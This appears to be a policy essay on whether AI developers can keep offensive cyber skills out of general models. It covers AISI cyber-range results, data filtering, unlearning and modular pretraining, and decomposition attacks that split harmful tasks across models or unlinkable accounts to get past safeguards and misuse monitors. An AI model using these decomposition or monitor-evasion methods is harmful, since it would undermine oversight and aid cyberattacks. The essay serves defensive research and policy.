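AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5. This appears to contradict Anthropic's results, especially those for CyScenarioBench, which, like the ranges, tests whole attacks.

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10, which AISI called comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

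AISI then made a similar range, "Doing Life", with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed all 23 steps by July. Opus 5 got to step 22, one further than either Mythos model reached, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than they did.

The third range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Opus 5 didn't finish it, but on average it got further than Mythos 5. Only a later version of Mythos Preview had finished it, in 3 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder. Oddly, Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results may depend a good deal on chance or on strengths peculiar to one model, and AISI drew no strong conclusion from them about attacks on industrial systems.

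The ranges and Anthropic's exploit tests mostly measure different things. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can make a lot of progress by recognising these weaknesses and using them in the right order. It has less need to build a difficult new exploit for a modern browser, the task on which Mythos 5 had its clearest advantage.

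This doesn't explain CyScenarioBench, where planning matters at least as much and Opus 5 still solved far fewer challenges than Mythos 5. The gap may be due to CyScenarioBench's monitoring, which responds to an intruder. Better judgement would matter more there because a mistake can end the attack. AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and nothing happens when a model sets off an alarm. A model can therefore recover from clumsy mistakes on those ranges, and it has a large budget of 100 million tokens per attempt in which to do so (a token is roughly a word or part of one).

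AISI's samples are also small. Eight successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 45% to 97%, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference between two models. Once models finish a range most of the time, the test has the same ceiling problem as OSS-Fuzz.

Both findings can therefore be correct. Leaving out cyber training may have kept Opus 5 behind at building hard exploits, but it had little or no such effect on attacking a small, poorly defended network. AISI judged all three models similarly capable of that if the attacker already had a way in. This matters for the hospital with old systems, because an intruder there may not need a difficult exploit.

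### Whether the missing training explains the gap

Opus 5 lags in exploit development, possibly because Anthropic withheld cyber training. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap as deliberate. If it is, a developer can release a model that programs as well as a restricted one but is noticeably worse at writing exploits.

But Opus 5's lack of cyber training can explain the gap only if Mythos 5 had such training and it made a difference. Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 don't establish how Mythos 5 was trained, and AISI's view of where the Mythos skills came from points towards general ability instead.

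General ability doesn't fully explain Opus 5's lag in exploit development either. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of overall capability, on which Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two are effectively level. Opus 5 did better on another internal test, in which models look for the causes of real faults in Anthropic's own systems. This result is useful evidence about transfer because diagnosing faults is similar to finding vulnerabilities.

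Something more specific must separate Mythos 5 from Opus 5, and it could be cyber training or size. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as the cheaper alternative to Fable 5, which suggests that Opus 5 is smaller, and a larger model might do better on the longest and hardest tasks without scoring higher on an average of many benchmarks. Training could also have given Mythos 5 more practice at long tasks of every kind, or made Opus 5 more reluctant to write attacks even with its classifiers switched off.

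OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol beat the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber at hard exploit development. This rough comparison does not favour cyber training as the explanation, though Sol may have had plenty of cyber training itself.

No developer has published results for two models that differ only in their cyber training. To make this comparison, a developer would start with one partly trained model and finish it twice, once with security exercises and once without. The second version would need an equal amount of other programming work of similar difficulty. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether a difference in skill came from the security exercises or from the first version's extra practice. Chance affects training, so the developer would ideally repeat the whole process several times.

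The tests would have to be new, private and hard enough that neither version came near the maximum score. They should measure finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits and carrying out whole attacks separately, because the existing evidence suggests that these skills transfer to different degrees. The developer would also have to make sure both versions were equally willing to attempt the tasks. It would need to test ordinary programming too, since the premise fails if the safer version is worse at it.

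To measure how much protection leaving out cyber training gives, the developer could add a small amount of it to the version that had none and see how fast that version catches up. If it catches up almost at once, the general model already had most of what it needed, and anyone able to retrain it could supply the rest. That would matter a great deal for a stolen or open-weight model, but little for one that stays on the developer's computers.

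Such an experiment would be expensive with models large enough to write difficult exploits. Smaller models would be cheaper to compare, but most would fail the hard tests with or without the training. Until someone runs the experiment, the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is good evidence that offensive skill transfers, but the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is only suggestive evidence that a developer can hold some of it back.

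### The gap since July

Anthropic's cheaper general line caught up with its restricted models about fifteen weeks after Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and reported that it matched or exceeded the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Mythos 5.1 was itself well ahead of Mythos 5 at exploit development.

If Anthropic kept cyber training out of Opus 5.5, as it had with Opus 5, general progress was enough to close the gap in exploit development too. If it added such training, the result is weaker evidence about transfer, but it would mean that Anthropic no longer relied on leaving that training out to keep the skill from its general models. Either way, Opus now had the skill and safeguards had to cover it. Anthropic said, however, that it saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

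Mythos 5.2 has since moved ahead again, at least at rediscovering published flaws. General models from other developers have also advanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in AISI's hardest range, so the ability to carry out a whole simulated attack is no longer limited to models made for security work. This result can't settle how much skill transfers, because it doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

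Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its general models as their cyber skills grew. It gave Opus 5 safeguards much like Fable 5's because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 in some respects. It temporarily widened the safety margin for Opus 5.5.

Cyber restrictions have also begun to reach smaller models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* that Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 in September with restrictions it had previously kept for its best models. Sonnet is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line, but the new version beat the company's flagship on a test of agentic coding. If programming skill brings offensive skill with it, a developer that wants to sell good programming models at every price will need to put cyber restrictions on each of them.

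## Removing a skill from a model's weights

Anthropic left planned cyber exercises out of Opus 5's training, but the model still learned from the many web pages about old attacks. Some researchers have gone further and tried to build models that lack a chosen ability altogether.

There are three main approaches. Data filtering leaves the relevant material out of the text a model learns from. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose a skill. Localisation confines what a model learns about a subject to a known set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. Most published tests remove knowledge of biology or medicine, not cyber skills, and use models far smaller than those that now write exploits.

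### Leaving material out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the leading test of data filtering. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and discarded about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

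The unfiltered model correctly answered about half of a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored little better than chance, with no measurable loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning. After 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, they still had much less knowledge of dangerous biology than the unfiltered model. Safeguards that earlier researchers had added to finished models failed within a few hundred steps.

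O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run 100 could run thousands. They think getting good text on dangerous biology would be harder, since the benchmark they used and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about software flaws is much easier to find, so this would probably be less of an obstacle for cyber skills.

A filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth when whole documents were discarded. The model trained without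 the medical words and phrases scored around chance on medical exams, and restoring its medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after a standard unlearning method. It lost a little of its knowledge of biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects.

This precision would be useful for cyber skills, because offensive knowledge often appears in the middle of ordinary programming discussions. But the small loss in biology happened because biology is so close to medicine. Removing offensive cyber skills could similarly damage programming, which is the subject closest to offensive security and the one a developer most needs to preserve.

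In 2025 Anthropic tested a filter for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%, and it showed no significant loss on code. These weapons have little to do with programming, so the result is a poor guide to how much coding ability a model would lose if cyber material were removed.

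### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model from scratch, which is very expensive. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts with a finished model, which the developer trains to do badly on examples of the unwanted ability while maintaining its performance on everything else.

The effect usually doesn't last. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models that had learned either English and Korean (100 million parameters) or basic arithmetic. They trained each model until its answers almost exactly matched those of a model that had never learned Korean, or had never learned to multiply and divide. The trained models still relearned these skills much faster than a model that had never had them could learn them. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's answers alone whether a skill is gone or only hidden.

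Lee and colleagues made unlearning last by distilling the unlearned model into a new one. The new model started with random parameters, so it learned the abilities that the old model's outputs displayed but not the hidden ones. In a version that needed less compute, they partly scrambled the old model's parameters instead of starting afresh. At the strongest setting, the unlearning lasted as well as perfect filtering and took 60–80% of the compute.

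The loss of general ability depended on the unlearning method. One method left the arithmetic model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to remove. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, so it removed less of the unwanted skills and did more damage to addition and subtraction.

Some research tries to remove cyber knowledge directly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports much worse performance on offensive-security questions, with minimal effect on general knowledge and harmless computing questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a different method on a 14-billion-parameter model, marking dangerous material during training instead of erasing it. The paper separates hands-on offensive text from conceptual or defensive discussion, and uses exam-style questions to check what the model keeps. Such questions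 mainly test what a model knows about security, so a model could fail a quiz on attack tools and still be able to work out why a program crashes.

*UNBIND* (2026) does measure programming ability. The method stopped two code models from reproducing particular programs they had memorised, reducing overlap with the originals by 97–99%. The models solved at most two fewer problems on one standard programming test and six fewer on another. That loss is very small, but the method blocks only memorised text. A model that can no longer recite a program may well be able to write another that does the same job. UNBIND also works while the model is running and leaves its weights unchanged, so anyone who stole the weights would still get the memorised code.

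### Confining a skill to removable parameters

Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters a little after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control which parameters change, depending on what the text is about. Biology text, for example, might change only the parameters reserved for biology. Deleting those parameters after training should remove the model's knowledge of biology and little else.

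*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning and 85 to 92 million after data filtering.

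Localisation handles mislabelled text better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With localisation, the model tends to store what it learns from such an article in the biology parameters anyway, because they already specialise in the subject. This could help with cyber material, which is hard to label.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to access control. They gave each model a small removable module for each of four subjects, one of them cybersecurity, and tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each module can be turned on or off separately, so one training run produces sixteen versions of a model. A developer could release a version without the cybersecurity module to the public and give vetted users a version that includes it.

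In models with 800 million parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as never training on that subject, and was about as hard to reverse. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

Roland and colleagues measured what remained by testing how well the model predicted text on the removed subjects, then finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that text equally well. In a harder test, only half of the training text had labels. After deletion, a model of 400 million parameters matched an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched one 85% of the way through. Localisation therefore removed more than filtering, but the model could still predict text on the removed subjects fairly well. The researchers suspect that in small models most of this ability comes from general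 knowledge of language.

In a test on children's stories, they also found that moving from the loosest separation to the strictest reduced the figure for removed topics from 89% to 69%, but also reduced general performance from 97% to 90%.

Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. But Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. This matters for security because the harm an attacker can do depends on the model's absolute ability.

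The cyber module learned from about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Many programmers need some of these subjects, such as operating systems. The rest of the model learned from data that included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. The experiment therefore removed academic knowledge, and the models were probably too small to write serious exploits anyway. It didn't test whether they could still find a flaw in a program.

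Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a system in which each owner of a dataset starts with the same public model of 7 billion parameters and separately trains an expert module on their own data. In one comparison, the full system of 37 billion parameters averaged 47.8 across a set of benchmarks, while an unrestricted model trained on all the data with twice the computing power averaged 51.5. A developer could leave out a security module, but every version would still contain the public model. If that model already programs well, every version would have much of the relevant skill.

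### Missing facts and missing skills

O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing abusive text, which filtering has not reliably prevented. Exploit development needs some precise knowledge, but it also depends on programming, debugging and reasoning, which a model learns from a wide range of documents and exercises. A useful coding model must keep these skills.

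Biology also differs from cyber work in that a model can't carry out a laboratory experiment just by writing text, so someone who lacks an important fact may be stuck if the model lacks it too. A coding agent can run a program, see what happens and try again, so it can discover some missing facts for itself, especially about software it can run on its own computer.

It's also hard to decide what a cyber filter should remove. Rathi and Radford note that their filter detects text about medical knowledge, which isn't always the text that gives a model medical ability. This problem could be much worse for cyber skills. A fix for a crashing program may teach a model a lot about exploitation without mentioning security. Even small amounts of text that the filter misses can matter. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

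In an online discussion of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien said it was "plausibly difficult" to filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering. But he had expected filtering biology to be difficult too, and he thought it was worth trying. One commenter objected that a capable model could reconstruct what the filter removed, using the same reasoning that makes it useful elsewhere. These experiments can't settle that disagreement, because the small models they used reason too poorly to reconstruct much.

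Filtering might still work for specialised knowledge. Few programmers need to know the quirks of a particular power-station controller, and a model is unlikely to work them out from general principles. Removing such details could make some attacks on infrastructure harder without much harm to the model's programming ability. It would do much less to stop attacks on ordinary software.

### A model that has never seen an exploit

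Suppose a developer removed every exploit, and every description of one, from a model's training data, but the model still understood memory management. In languages such as C, the programmer has to set aside enough memory for each piece of data. If a program sets aside too little for a user's name and doesn't check the length, a long name can overwrite the data stored next to it.

A good coding model has to recognise this mistake to fix it. It also has to know that the overwritten data might control what the program does next, so that it can tell an urgent bug from a harmless one. A model that does both has already found the vulnerability and understood why it is dangerous, so removing the exploits would probably do little to stop it finding flaws of this kind.

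Writing a working exploit would be harder. Modern systems have defences against memory errors, and attackers have spent decades developing ways around them. A model that had never read about those methods would have to reinvent them. This would take time and many failed attempts, and the model might never manage the hardest targets. But people invented these methods from their understanding of how computers work, so reinventing them is possible in principle.

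The arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues is a rough parallel. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, yet their small model could add without being able to multiply, so knowing the parts of a skill doesn't guarantee having the whole skill. But a person who understands addition can work out multiplication with some thought, and a model that reasons well can probably do the same. Removing exploits should therefore protect less as models get better at reasoning.

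Nobody has published a test of a strong coding model that was trained on almost no exploit material and is large enough for the result to matter. Opus 5 comes closest, but its training data presumably included material about exploits. To build a suitable model, a developer would have to find and remove exploit material from billions of documents while keeping the bug reports and fixes from which the model learns to program.

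### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also get missing information from its users. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

This test is fairly easy, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them using the abstract. Applying an unfamiliar technique to a real program is much harder than finding an answer in a paragraph. A small model might fail even with a good description of the technique, but a strong coding model would have a much better chance.

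*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) tested whether written guidance improved an AI agent's performance on offensive-security tasks. The agent attempted 15 challenges three times each. It succeeded in 77.8% of attempts without the guidance and 86.7% with the fullest version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the agent was already fairly good at these tasks, so it may have had little to learn from the guidance. A model with gaps in its knowledge could gain much more.

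Filtering is therefore limited as a way to confine cyber skills, because it is best at removing facts, which are the easiest thing to put back through a prompt. Programming and reasoning are much harder to supply that way, but a useful coding model already has them.

If the filtered model can search the web, it can look up much of what its developer removed, so the developer would have to filter the search results as well. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about biology models that consult related proteins as they work. O'Brien and colleagues counter that a search tool limits how much the model itself adds, since a person could use the same tool directly. This is a good argument if the person needs only a fact, but it is weaker if they need help turning that fact into working code.

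A filtered model may program well but lack knowledge of past attacks. A second model could supply that knowledge just as well as a search engine could, even if it programs poorly. Filtering the first model would then achieve little unless the second model's developer also restricted what that model could explain.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a method called circuit breaking could stop a model from using dangerous biology even when the answer was in the prompt. The method trains the model so that its internal processing breaks down on the unwanted subject. None of their defences, alone or combined, withstood every attack they tried. Circuit breaking would also make a model less useful for cyber work, because a model that couldn't use a description of a security flaw couldn't help a programmer fix it.

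Filtering still has some advantages when the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the missing information has to arrive through the prompt or a search, a safety classifier may detect it. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to do more of its reasoning in writing, which would give the classifier more evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could give everyone the filtered model and only trusted users access to a library of the missing material. The developer would still have to stop other users from bringing in the same material themselves.

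None of this helps with an open-weight model on someone's own machine, because they can run it without a prompt classifier. Filtering its training data could make the model less dangerous when used alone, but users could still connect it to any search engine or other model.

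## When parts that are safe alone combine into something that is not

The third premise is that nobody can rebuild a restricted skill by combining things available without access to the restricted model. Suppose two clerks each know half of the code to a vault. A background check on either would find nothing wrong, but together they could open it. Similarly, a developer can show that each part of a system is safe without showing that the whole system is.

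Security specialists dealt with this problem in government secrecy and in databases long before language models existed. Their work shows how much a control has to track to stop harmless parts from combining into something harmful.

### Secrets made of harmless facts

American secrecy rules have let officials classify a collection of facts even when every fact in it is unclassified. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allowed this only when the collection revealed an additional association or relationship that qualified for secrecy and that the individual items did not already reveal.

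The *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s US government survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, gives the example of a company that works for a government agency. The company's and agency's names may both be public while the link between them is secret. Sometimes information becomes sensitive only because there is a lot of it. A telephone operator will give a caller one employee's number but not the whole directory.

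Ashby and colleagues point out that nobody has to break a security mechanism to learn such secrets. Similarly, recombination, unlike a jailbreak, does not require defeating a safeguard. Every safeguard may have worked as its developer intended, which leaves nothing obvious to repair.

Databases have a version of this called the inference problem, in which users work out protected information from answers they are allowed to have. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) uses the example of a list of nine political donors. Users can ask only for group totals, such as the sum from everyone in the sugar industry, not for one donor's contribution.

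Suppose a user already knows that a steel company in the Northeast gave $60,000. The three sugar donors gave a total of $120,000, and the three Northeast donors gave a total of $90,000. Two donors belong to both groups, so the sugar donor outside the Northeast must have given $30,000 more than the steel company, or $90,000. A user who asks for all twelve available totals can work out every contribution without knowing any in advance.

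Whether an answer is safe therefore depends on what the user already knows, including what earlier answers revealed. Dobkin and colleagues also proved that limiting the number of questions and how much they overlap can protect such a database. But their proof required them to specify every record and every permitted question, and nobody has a comparable list of the questions whose answers together would enable a cyberattack.

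### A rule that depends on what someone has already seen

Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned a rule from finance into a mathematical model. Under the rule, an analyst who advises companies must not hold inside information about two competitors. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening one oil company's files, the analyst may still open a bank's but not a second oil company's. If the analyst had started with the second oil company, the first would be off limits instead.

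A secrecy label on the files could not enforce this rule, because neither oil company's files are more secret than the other's. The computer has to keep a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and check it before granting any request. Another rule limits which files people may write to, because otherwise an analyst could copy an oil company's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises the rival oil company might read them.

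The model works only if one authority sees every access. It treats a new user as knowing nothing, because it can count only what people have read through the system. Brewer and Nash also insist that the rule apply to people, not to the programs they run, since otherwise one person could open two competitors' files with two different programs. A bank can come close to meeting these requirements because it knows its staff and holds the files.

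An AI provider has much less information. It sees requests to its own models, but not those sent to other companies' models or to a model running on someone's own computer. A new account has an empty history even if its owner has worked on the same project elsewhere for months. One person may also have several accounts, which is the same problem Brewer and Nash had with one person running several programs.

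A bank also knows in advance which companies compete, whereas a provider would need to know which combinations of answers are dangerous, when most of the parts are ordinary programming help. Databases have similar problems, according to a University of Waterloo lecture. Keeping a history of each user's queries takes a lot of resources and fails when users collude, and people can put the pieces together outside the database by talking to each other.

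### Findings on AI models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combinations of models produced harmful outputs, including hacking scripts, much more often than any of the models did alone. The study used the Claude 3 family, the image generator DALL-E 3, and open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, all of which are now several generations old. In one of the coding tests, AI models wrote the tasks and graded the results, and no security professionals checked them. The exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to what people could do today.

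In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) found that answers to innocuous questions could together reveal information that a model's safeguards were supposed to withhold. They tested now-old versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions, which is a much easier task than producing a working exploit.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persists in newer models, up to GPT-5. It used questions that weak models could not answer and safety-trained models refused. Only about 1% of the generated questions were hard and dangerous enough to keep. The main results come from 50 biology questions, so they are good evidence that splitting up a task can still defeat safeguards but weak evidence about cyber skills.

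These three studies show that the third premise is false as a general principle. None of them tested whether a combination of general-access models can match a restricted model at a hard offensive task, so they don't show how badly the premise fails for the skills that developers now restrict.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why improving any one model would not solve the problem. A phishing email may only tell someone about a deadline and ask them to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Dual-use programming requests raise the same difficulty.

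Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some safety measures make sense at the model level and that blanket rules against them are unhelpful.

The two positions are compatible when applied to restricted models. Even if safety in general depends on the whole system, withholding one part could still make a particular attack much less likely. The size of this effect depends on what that part contributes and what could replace it.

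### A task with ten steps

A task might have ten steps, all of which must succeed. General-access models can do the first nine, each with a 0.95 chance of success, and the restricted model is good at the tenth. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the first nine is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 0.63. The chance of completing the whole task is that figure multiplied by the chance of completing the tenth step.

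| What does the tenth step | Chance for that step | Chance for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted model | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Nothing suitable | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| A partial substitute | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The restriction cuts the chance of success by a factor of 18 when there is no good substitute, but by a factor of only 1.8 when the partial substitute is available. The other nine steps don't affect these factors, which depend only on how the restricted model compares with the best alternative for the tenth step. A substitute can therefore be clearly worse than the restricted model and still remove most of the protection.

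Repeated attempts weaken the restriction further, because an attacker may need only one success. Someone with a 3% chance of success on each attempt who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model fails because it lacks some idea, it will probably fail for the same reason next time, so 20 attempts may raise the chance of success much less than calculated. But someone who can save their progress doesn't have to start again each time. If they retry only the tenth step, with a 0.05 chance of success each time, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time.

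Detection greatly lowers the attacker's chance of success. If a defender has a one-in-five chance of noticing and stopping the effort after each failed attempt at the whole task, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is only about 14%, however many attempts they are willing to make.

A gate therefore works best where the attack needs the restricted step, the step has no good substitute, and failed attempts are likely to attract attention. Vulnerability finding often does have a good substitute, since Opus 5 found common flaws about as often as Mythos 5. Exploit development against a modern browser is a better candidate for a gate, at least while the restricted models keep a clear lead, but AISI's simulated networks showed that not every attack needs it.

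Whether anyone notices an attacker's failure depends on where it happens. A mistake inside a company's monitored network may set off an alarm. A failed exploit on the attacker's own copy of a program alerts nobody at the target, though if the attacker is using a hosted model, its provider might still notice the requests.

### Ordinary tools and people as substitutes

People without access to a restricted AI model can substitute conventional tools and their own skill, which AI developers' access restrictions don't cover. Security staff have long used software that scans networks for weak points and software that feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Public databases list known flaws, some of which already have published exploits. A competent person can do some of the remaining work by hand.

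A general-access model might then contribute only the explanations that help someone use these tools. Requests for such explanations look like ordinary technical support, and most of them are. Anthropic's categories partly allow for this by treating flaw discovery as low-risk when other tools would find the same flaws anyway. But a developer will tend to overestimate how much the restriction protects if it measures uplift by comparing its restricted model with its public model used without other tools. It should compare the restricted model with a capable person who has the public model and the usual tools.

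Combining parts also adds work that the ten-step example leaves out. Someone has to choose the tools, move results between them and recognise when a result is wrong. Suppose this adds five steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success. The chance of completing the task with the partial substitute then falls from 0.32 to about 0.24. A novice would probably do much worse, because beginners may struggle to spot mistakes in joining the parts. A model that carries out the whole task by itself would spare them this work, so restricting it may deter beginners even when experts can manage without it.

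This advantage will shrink as general models get better at using other software. A coding agent can already run tools, read their output and decide what to try next, which is much of the work of combining those tools.

### Monitoring many requests together

One reply to the argument from recombination is that a provider can look for patterns in everything a user asks instead of judging each request alone. Brewer and Nash's system similarly checks what an analyst has already read.

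Brown and colleagues measured how much this helps. They scored each monitor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored 0.60 when it judged the parts of split-up tasks one at a time. Training it on examples of such parts raised its score to 0.76.

The researchers then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history and had a model judge them together. This raised the trained classifier's score only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised the score of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Judging a collection of requests takes more reasoning than judging one, so the larger model could probably use the history better. Both models are old, and a current one might score higher. But attackers who adapted to the defence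 could still make it raise many more false alarms.

More recent monitors do better when all the evidence is in one place. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 conversations in which an AI agent carries out tasks for a user. The monitors that judged the agent's actions, rather than the content of the messages, scored 0.95 on harmful tasks that the user had split up. The test favours the monitor, because it can read the whole conversation. An AI model also wrote the agent's side and simulated the results of the agent's actions, so real traffic may be harder to judge.

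Even in this setting, every monitor did poorly at timing its warnings on split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it completed the harmful goal. A warning that comes too early interrupts work that may be innocent. Once the goal is complete, a warning may still help the provider close an account or assist an investigation, but the provider can't take back an answer it has already given.

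False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than you would expect from these scores, because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A monitor that catches 80% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 innocent users. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged users would be planning an attack. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, which would be far too many for a large provider to investigate by hand.

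The provider could block every flagged user automatically, but that would turn away many of the defenders it wants to help. Similarly, Glukhov and colleagues show mathematically that defences which limit what a model's answers reveal in combination also make the model less useful to honest users.

Human reviewers can do some of what an automatic monitor can't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account after the fact is much easier than judging a request as it arrives, because the account may contain hundreds of requests and the reviewer has time to think. After an attack, investigators can also compare it with what the account asked for. This kind of review deters attackers and limits further damage, so it does little against someone who needs to succeed only once and doesn't fear prosecution. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2024 that developers published too little for outsiders to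 tell how well their monitoring worked.

### Requests that a provider cannot connect

All this assumes that the provider can tell which requests belong together. Brown and colleagues assume in their benchmark that the provider can trace every request to a single user. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences when the provider couldn't link an attacker's accounts. None reliably stopped attacks within the study's strict limits on wrongful blocks, which were 1% of harmless requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

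Part of the result is mathematical. If two sets of requests look identical to the provider, but one person collects all the answers to the first set while the answers to the second go to unrelated people, no monitor, however intelligent, can tell the two cases apart by analyzing the requests. The provider needs some other kind of evidence or control. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable ways to link accounts, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

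Developers have the most evidence of identity for the users they have vetted for their restricted models. To counter recombination, they would need that evidence for users of their general-access models too. Asking all of those users for identity documents would make it harder to spread work over many accounts, but it would also reduce privacy and exclude some honest users. It still wouldn't connect a person's accounts at different companies.

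No provider sees another's traffic, so Anthropic's 30-day records would show only part of a job split between its models and OpenAI's. Providers would have to share information to get closer to the single authority that Brewer and Nash's model requires.

Major companies have shown that they can act together on cyber threats. In August, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported on an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others called on governments and technology companies to act. But agreeing on a public warning is much easier than exchanging evidence about customers. Such an exchange would need rules on what counts as suspicious, how long companies may keep each other's data, and how a wrongly flagged customer can appeal.

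In the simplest arrangement, a provider would warn the others when it bans an account for an attempted attack. This could stop a known attacker from moving to another company, if the companies could recognise the same person. It would do much less against recombination, because each provider may have seen only requests that looked harmless and so have no reason to send a warning.

To find those cases, the companies would have to compare ordinary traffic, including the work of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. They might limit the loss of privacy by comparing only requests related to security, but those would still include much sensitive work by defenders. A shared store of defenders' unfixed vulnerabilities would attract thieves. The comparison would also miss any steps that someone carried out with ordinary security tools or with an open-weight model on their own computer.

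## What can be done without any restricted model

The fourth premise is that the skills a developer restricts are not available elsewhere. Open-weight models challenge this premise most, because they run without any provider monitoring them. How serious the challenge is depends on how capable those models are.

### What a gate withholds

Suppose a restricted model can write working exploits for 60 out of 100 known flaws, and the best unrestricted model can write them for 10 of those 60. The restriction then keeps 50 exploits from people without access. If the unrestricted model improves until it can manage 50 of the 60, the restriction withholds only 10, even though the restricted model and the vetting haven't changed. The restriction now gives less protection, but the developer still turns away as many defenders as before.

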